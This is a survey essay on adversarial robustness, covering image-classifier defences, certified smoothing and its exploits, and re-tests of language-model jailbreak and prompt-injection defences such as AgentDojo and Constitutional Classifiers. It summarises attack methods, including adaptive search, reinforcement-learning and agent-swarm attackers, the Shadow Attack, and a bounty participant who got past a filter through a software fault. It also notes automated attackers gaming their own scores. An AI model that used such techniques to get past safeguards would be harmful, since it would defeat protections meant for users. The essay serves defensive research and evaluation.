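Papers on robust models seldom state how accurate an undefended model would be. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. MeanSparse leads all four tracks:

| Track | Leader without attack | Leader under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
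| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

(CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, since the best ordinary models often have different architectures. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. Where the design matched exactly, the average loss was 7.9 points on the first CIFAR-10 track, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The averages that include similar designs are less reliable. For example, the implied baseline for the CIFAR-100 leader is 95.34%, which Bunzel reports elsewhere in the paper as the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

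In Amini and colleagues' results, a ResNet-18 classified 94.36% of unattacked inputs correctly after ordinary training and 84.59% after adversarial training, so the adversarially trained version made almost three times as many mistakes.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. With the usual ten PGD steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce hundreds of millions more. Their best model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, a very large number for a model that sorts tiny images into ten classes.

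Adversarial training can now take less computation for small models. The safeguarded fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* left a ResNet-18 with 50.44% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 50.51% for a version trained with many attack steps. But this result doesn't establish that the method also works at 75% accuracy.

### Has progress levelled off?

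Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect training images, one of these reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Converted to accuracy, that limit is about 90%.

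The fit implied that the previous record model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old model, which had 267 million. Under the same fit, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This is nearly a billion times the computation behind the paper's own record, so the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

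To find out where the 90% limit came from, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three of them and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to label these images. The researchers judged that 727 no longer recognisably showed the original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like a different animal. The usual assumption that a change within the budget preserves the true label is false for these 727 images.

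Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. That is close to the predicted limit, but the sample was only three members of the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than people. The more useful finding is that 100% is the wrong target, because some of the attacked images are invalid. Removing those 727 images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

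Since then the leaderboard has moved by 1.57 points, all from MeanSparse, and the newest leaderboard model in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024. Earlier gains were almost 22 points between Mądry's model and October 2020, then about five more by 2023. Progress under this threat model has clearly slowed, but it is less clear that it has reached a ceiling. The lack of new entries may mean that people are submitting fewer models, and even the pessimistic forecast leaves about 15 points to gain.

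*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) makes a rival claim of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, for a randomised network without adversarial training. It uses the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with 20 draws per step. The lead over MeanSparse is only 1.35 points, with a stated uncertainty of 0.76. A standard suite is also least informative for this kind of model, so the claim needs to be tested with an independent adaptive attack before it counts as a record.

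Other kinds of test also suggest slow returns from scale. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models under black-box changes such as masks, noise and shifts of style. Ten times as much training data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. They concluded that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale alone. But their attacks did not search for the worst change within a small size limit, so the percentages don't carry over to RobustBench.

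### Randomised smoothing

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, says that uncertified defences respond to particular attacks and usually give little resistance to others. This underrates adversarial training, which has withstood attacks invented years later, though only a proof can rule out a better attack.

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get a proof for a large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its exact guarantee in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method takes any classifier and builds a new one by voting:

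1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the label that wins the most votes.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, no change with an ℓ2 size below

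R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the winner. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof assumes the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. Moving the input by δ moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. The winner loses the most votes if the boundary of its region is a flat surface at right angles to the movement. Even then, its probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% and the runner-up with at most 25%. At 0.64, both could be at 50%, so the guarantee ends. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's gradients or design, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing them.

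Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to calculate a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and each certified prediction takes many times more computation than an ordinary one. If the vote is too close, the classifier returns no label.

### How much anyone can certify

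Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the label. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack of that size.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and others raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model before classifying it. Purification defences use similar components, but this method adds noise of a known size, and the votes across the noisy copies support a proof.

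A radius of 0.5 is small for such large images. An ImageNet image at the usual 224×224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and within that radius an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only a third of one step in eight-bit colour. On a CIFAR-10 image, the radius of 0.64 from the example covers an equal change of about 3/255. Covering every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the winning class would need about 99.98% of the votes.

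Other certificates avoid sampling. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the vector of output scores never moves further, in ℓ2 distance, than the input does. If the top score leads the next by 0.2, no change to the input smaller than 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 can close the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites a certified accuracy of 78.1% for networks trained with additional data. This figure is presumably for a radius of 36/255, also about 0.14, which research on these networks usually reports. In the paper's own experiments, more training data helped less and less when the network stayed the same size.

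At RobustBench's harder ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is far below the best accuracy measured under attack. Zhang, Jiang and others certified 40.06% on CIFAR-10 in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022), while the leading adversarially trained model scores 75.28% under attack. These figures come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the robustness of either one.

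### What a proof leaves open

A certificate covers only changes within its radius, measured in the distance metric used for the proof. Slightly rotating a picture or changing its brightness can easily exceed an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, even though a person would still recognise the object.

*Breaking Certified Defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes a smoothed classifier certify a wrong label. The attack's changes to a picture are large in total but smooth and similar across the colour channels, so they look like faint shadows or a change of light. They push the picture well inside the region of the wrong label, so the classifier chooses that label by a wide margin and certifies it with a large radius. The certificate is valid, since no small change to the shadowed picture would alter the label. But the label is still wrong, and anyone who took a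 large radius as a sign that the picture was genuine would trust it.

This doesn't refute the theorem, because the altered picture lies outside the certified distance from the original. Certified accuracy on a test set is also still meaningful, because the tester knows the true labels. When the classifier is in use, nobody knows the true labels, and a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable.

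The code can also fail to match the proof, because theorems use exact numbers and computers round them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for networks that a verification program had wrongly declared safe because it ignored rounding errors. In smoothing, the program must use one set of noisy copies to pick the likely winner and a separate set to estimate pA, or the stated confidence no longer holds. Someone therefore still needs to check a certified defence's code and attack the defence within its certified radius, where a single successful attack would prove that something is wrong.

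### A proof that tests detectors

Proofs can also help to judge defences that have none. Tramèr showed how in 2022, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a classifier comes with a detector that may reject inputs, and on some share of test images the pair is robust at distance ε. That means it accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr turns this pair into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2:

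1. Take an input z, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from the original image x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label that the original classifier gives to that image.

The search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x. Since the detector accepted that image, its label must be correct. The distance is halved because the attacker and the search can each move the image by up to ε/2.

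The new classifier is useless in practice because its search would take too long. At ε/2 = 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values in eight-bit colour, so the number of images to search has more than 3,700 digits. The reduction ignores computing time, but it needs no extra training data, so a detector that works would show that the existing data are already enough for a classifier with the stated robustness.

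This gives readers a quick test of a paper's claims. Suppose a team reports a detector and classifier that together withstand 95% of attacks at an ℓ∞ distance of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, counting rejected clean images as failures. The reduction turns this into a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best model on RobustBench has 75.28%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would reach about 90%. Either the team has made a major advance in robust classification, or its attack was too weak. When Tramèr applied this test to more than a dozen published detectors, most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

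An implausible result doesn't refute a detector's claim, because nobody has proved that a classifier with unlimited computing time couldn't be that robust. A detector might in principle succeed where practical classifiers fail. A detector evaluated with a weak attack also passes the test if its reported figure, at half the distance, is no better than what adversarial training already achieves.

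## What happened when language-model defences were re-tested

Developers of language-model defences have mostly tested them in ways that had already failed for image classifiers. Some ran a fixed list of known attacks, while others ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget and didn't adapt it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the earlier re-tests of image defences, and the study appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

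### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, which they sorted into four groups:

- Prompting defences change the text around the input. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from outside material, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
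- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on known attacks.
- Filters use a separate model to label text as safe or unsafe. The four in the study were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the input, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway.

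All the attackers repeatedly proposed a text, scored the system's response and used the most promising attempts to write the next ones. The gradient attacker computed which words to change, as PGD does for pixels, but this works much less reliably than on images because text can't change in tiny steps. Nasr and colleagues used it only on RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that received the method section of the defence's paper and was trained on how well its attempts scored. The search attacker used a language model to write variations on earlier attempts, up to 800 per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

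Automated attackers sometimes raise their score without the attack succeeding. The reinforcement-learning attacker, for example, raised its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### Fixed attacks against adaptive ones

Eight of the twelve defences could run on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles e-mail, calendars, messages and travel bookings while an attacker plants text in what it reads. The next table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the adaptive search on 80 scenarios. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, which shows how much each defence interferes with the agent's normal work.

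| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 59% |
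| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 5% (inventors: 2%) | 96% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign and Spotlighting | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 1% | 99% | 68% |
| MetaSecAlign and Prompt Sandwiching | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 4% | 99% | 79% |

In the main text, Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against the two prompting defences rose from "as low as 1%" to above 95%. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a model already trained with MetaSecAlign to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack, from 30% to 28%. A reader who saw only the 1% might credit Spotlighting with protection that came mostly from the training.

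MetaSecAlign is the clearest example of a misleading result from a fixed test. Its training reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but reduced the adaptive search's success rate only from 100% to 96%. The model had learned to resist the kinds of attack it was trained on. Adversarial training of image classifiers avoids this problem by generating new attacks during training.

PIGuard did best under the adaptive search, but an attacker still succeeded in 71% of scenarios, and the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as without a filter. Part of PIGuard's resistance may come from flagging too many harmless inputs. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep any robustness if they were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

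The remaining four defences were tested on other benchmarks, which were the same as those in their original papers or close to them. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attacker reached 96% against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded in every test against StruQ. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but the attacker got past it every time. It also got the model to do a different task from the one the user had set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model.

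On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew MELON's paper and code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped about one attack in five.

### A model that resisted more

The same search was less successful on GPT-5 Mini, a small model from OpenAI. It succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. With the other four defences, it succeeded in 69% to 81% of scenarios.

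Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. That is true for three of the four models they studied, but Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini looks like an exception. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 47% over 80 scenarios, which is too large a drop to dismiss easily as chance. However, they ran the search only once per scenario and say its results vary a lot between runs. They believe a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

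The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Any defence added to this model would therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate on the fixed test, whether or not it did anything.

### People against automated search

In the competition, participants tried to plant text that would mislead an agent. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

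In 2025, a very good human attacker was about as successful as the automated search, and a large group of people was much more successful. Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated tests. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because it compares hundreds of them with a single run of the search, so it is fairer to look at individuals. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

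Although the crowd succeeded, individual attempts often failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% when the same model had no defence. MELON seems to have made the attack considerably harder for a typical participant, although it did not stop everyone. In other comparisons, the success rate was higher with the defence than without it. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people made different numbers of attempts on each challenge, and each defence had only one task pair, so these rates are a poor way to rank defences.

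### What the twelve results don't cover

Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed, but they did not choose the twelve at random, so that proportion isn't an estimate of how many language-model defences would fail in general. They also warn against comparing the defences with each other, because the benchmarks differ.

The researchers deliberately gave their attackers a large budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. When the search succeeded, it usually used little of that budget, with medians between 13 and 110 attempts depending on the model and defence. The search had a more serious advantage against filters, because it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker often would not have.

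The study's most important omission is systems that plan their actions before reading outside text. In CaMeL, the best known, text planted by an attacker can't add a new action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and two similar systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They argue that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks and so make agents less useful. Several of the researchers had helped to build CaMeL, so this criticism doesn't come from rivals. But this omission means the study covers defences that depend on a model recognising or ignoring an attack, and not those that limit what a deceived model can do.

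### Two more re-tests of agents

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The 100 test cases came from an existing benchmark. In half of them the attacker wanted the agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and in the other half to steal data. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence, and optimised text to add to the planted instruction. The attack success rate was above 50% against every defence.

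Two of the defences show the difference between a strong general attack and an adaptive one. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that optimisation tends to produce. A paraphraser rewords text from outside sources to disrupt any optimised attack text it contains. The table gives the attack success rate for text optimised against an undefended agent and for text optimised against each defence.

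| Defence | Agent | General attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns come from optimised attacks, so computing power alone doesn't explain the difference. Detectors failed in the same way. A language model asked to spot injections caught 72% of the original injections on the Llama agent but none of the adaptive ones.

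Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each defence alone and did not measure its effect on ordinary use. Their headline comparison also needs careful reading, because simple injections succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent. A rate above 50% therefore reflects the strength of the optimised text more than any harm done by the defence. Their eight defences and the twelve tested by Nasr and colleagues do not make twenty different defences, because both groups tested Prompt Sandwiching and a detector from the company Protect AI.

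A third re-test, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks. It used six adaptive attacks against seven of the same twelve defences, with a small Qwen model as the agent. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. With a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

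Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time in these tests, far less often than Nasr and colleagues found. The models and attacks were different, so the lower success rates don't contradict the higher ones, and judgements of the defences should start from the highest well-founded rate. The size of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in this study is also uncertain, because He and colleagues tested fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

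### Why fixed attacks find so little

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a fixed list of attacks allows and also learns from each one. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated these two advantages. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers all earlier rounds, but the defender starts afresh each round. The 945 contests used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles.

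Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (The ICML 2026 abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0%, with the same 0% to 1% for the first round.) The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer contest would have produced higher figures.

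More attempts alone would not have had this effect. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 tries but let only some of them see their earlier attempts. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none.

They also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had first fooled, but in only 12% on the other two models. Even a model with many undiscovered weaknesses would therefore probably show an attack success rate near zero on a published list of old attacks.

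### Defences that withstood an adaptive test

A few later defences have done better, though in most cases only their inventors have tested them. One of them, RETA (He et al.), trains a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. In its inventors' tests, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. The same kinds of attack succeeded up to 50% of the time against other defences, so this result is more informative than a score on a fixed list of attacks. But the inventors collected RETA's training attacks by attacking a frozen model before training began. An attacker who optimises for longer against the finished model might find types of attack that this collection lacks.

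Asking a model to be careful can also help in some situations. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, attackers' wins fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. In a scenario that relied on forged authority, their wins fell from 13 of 45 to none. In one where the model had to keep a password secret, they won 18 of 45 both with and without the paragraph. The search for attacks lasted only 15 rounds, so the lack of wins in the forged-authority scenario is weaker evidence than it looks.

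Other defences put the protection outside the model, in ordinary program code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that improved its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that survived used a program to check each answer before the user saw it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits this task because the operator knows in advance which secrets to look for. A program that recognises every harmful answer or unwanted action is much harder to write.

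Progent checks an agent's actions instead of its answers, and blocks any action its rules don't allow. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested it independently on AgentDojo with a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

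The special attack should have done at least as well as the fixed ones, so it was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues call their result one small data point, from one weak model and one hand-written attack. They also point out that researchers have mostly used fixed attacks to test systems of this kind, including CaMeL. CaMeL's inventors reported no successful injections within its threat model, and the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. CaMeL's design is a good reason to expect it to do better than a filter, but nobody has yet tested it as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the filters.

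*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines both approaches and reports their results separately. A proof covers who may authorise an action, and no adaptive attack got past that boundary. The other part relies on prompts to stop planted instructions from affecting the model's answers, and it let through 6% of fixed attacks and 13% of adaptive ones. These are also the inventors' own measurements.

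### Stronger models make stronger attackers

By late 2026, the standard tests had become too easy for the leading models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks collected in a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the problem was solved, they built an attacker from cooperating AI agents.

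Researchers wrote 100 new scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. A model might refuse a harmful action because it recognises the danger, even after an injection has fooled it. A harmless goal removes that protection. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts, and in 66 when it had up to 320. With up to 320 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10 scenarios, and three open-weight models resisted in one each.

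Those figures are for attacks run by Gemini 4 Argon itself. When Kurakin and colleagues used three weaker Gemini models as attackers, with 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in at least 99% of scenarios. A tester with only the weaker attackers would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was almost perfectly robust.

The figure of less than 1% for human attacks comes from replaying attacks written for other systems, so it doesn't show that people have become worse attackers than programs. People attacking Gemini 4 Argon directly might do much better. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that Google adds outside its models, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's products.

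Other results suggest real progress. Within 25 attempts, the new attacker fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its outside protections on, in only six of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. In 2025, the search had fooled an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 80, and in half of them within about 13 attempts. The attackers and protections differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the newer system was clearly harder to fool in those scenarios. On the new scenarios with harmless goals, however, Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside protections off resisted the strongest attacker in only one case out of 100.

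## How far the lessons carry over to language models

Most claims for language-model defences failed when researchers re-tested them, as most claims for image defences had. But some differences between the two problems favour the attacker, while others give the defender new tools.

In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini made the pessimistic case to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He said that researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years, but had made very limited progress on a task any five-year-old can do. Yet they had an advantage that people looking for bugs in compiled programs lack, because anyone who can train a network can attack it with the same gradient descent, applied to the input instead of the weights. Much of that advantage is lost with language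 models, so Carlini expected the same history again, "but worse". He advised his listeners to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include Carlini and Tramèr, develop this argument in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They first compare the attacker's goals for image classifiers and language models. An attack on an image of a cat, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, succeeds if the label changes, which one line of code can check. An attack on a language model might aim to elicit harmful instructions for making a weapon. No formula separates harmful instructions from harmless ones, and people without expert knowledge can't reliably tell whether the instructions would work.

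Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. An image attacker must keep the image recognisable, but a forbidden output is forbidden whatever prompt produced it. The attacker can write a sentence or a book, or hold a long conversation. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also retrain it, which would be pointless as an attack on an image classifier. Without an agreed limit, researchers can't compare two defences the way they compare image defences at the same maximum perturbation ε.

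Searching for an attack is also harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. There is also no loss function for harmfulness, so attackers often maximise the probability that the answer opens with an agreeable phrase. A model can open that way and then produce nothing useful, or give a harmful answer with a different opening. Several image evaluations were also spoiled by a loss that didn't reliably track the attack's success, but nobody knows a loss that reliably tracks harmfulness. Defending is harder too, because adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack and smoothing needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Developers mostly train on attacks they already know.

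Rando and colleagues add that the strongest attacks on language models often come from people. This is less true now than when they first made the argument in 2025, because automated attackers have improved.

The third difficulty is evaluation. The side effects of an image defence show up as lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, but a language model can be made safe by refusing everything, so testers also have to measure how useful it still is across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update their systems without notice, so two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different defences.

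The argument applies better to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues list unclear goals as a problem for both, but acknowledge that the goal of an injection is often clear. For example, a program can check whether the agent sent the e-mail that the attacker wanted.

### Four reasons to expect better

Carlini accepted in his talk that defence might be much easier for text than for images, because text has fewer possible inputs. An image can have a million continuous dimensions, while a text might have a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), each chosen from about 100,000. That still allows 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts, which is too many to check and more than the roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a CIFAR-10 image within 8/255.

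A better form of the argument is that an attacker can't make thousands of invisible changes to text that add up, as they did in the toy classifier, and so has to make changes that a filter could notice. Carlini replied that even if the problem is easier for text, evaluating defences is much harder. He could judge an image defence in two days, but thought nobody could judge a language-model defence that quickly. The twelve re-tests he later took part in show that researchers can now expose many weak defences, but confirming that a defence is strong is as hard as ever.

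A second hope is that a language model's safeguard only has to prevent certain outputs, whatever the context. The label "guacamole" is right for some images and wrong for others, but a language model should never explain how to build a bomb. Schwinn and colleagues add that harmful text should be easier to detect than adversarial images. Image detectors had to find an imperceptible change in the input, and the output was only a label. A filter on a language model can check the model's answer, which must contain the harmful information in a usable form to help the attacker. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless ones.

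Other researchers argue that several imperfect layers of defence may lower the risk enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layers have protected users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard to test. They also accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but see hardly any progress against worst-case attacks. Tests of deployed safeguards provide evidence on both points.

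### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the filters that Anthropic built around its Claude models. They began with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution", and had a language model turn it into sample questions and answers. They then rephrased and translated these samples, rewrote some in the style of known attacks, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, while the other checks the answer as the model writes it and stops the output when the estimated harm passes a threshold.

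Sharma and colleagues targeted universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field, because they reasoned that an amateur making a weapon would need many detailed and reliable answers. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 took an active part. Based on usage logs, the estimated effort was about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No participant got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One participant's report appeared to show this, but the attack relied on a software fault that kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged it.

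This prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested it on machine-written attacks, 10,000 of them according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. So people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the improved version, which had the low refusal rate, had faced only a fixed set of attacks.

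Anthropic then opened a model guarded by filters to the public for a week in February 2025. In about 3,700 hours, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people succeeded on all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, since they learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the test.

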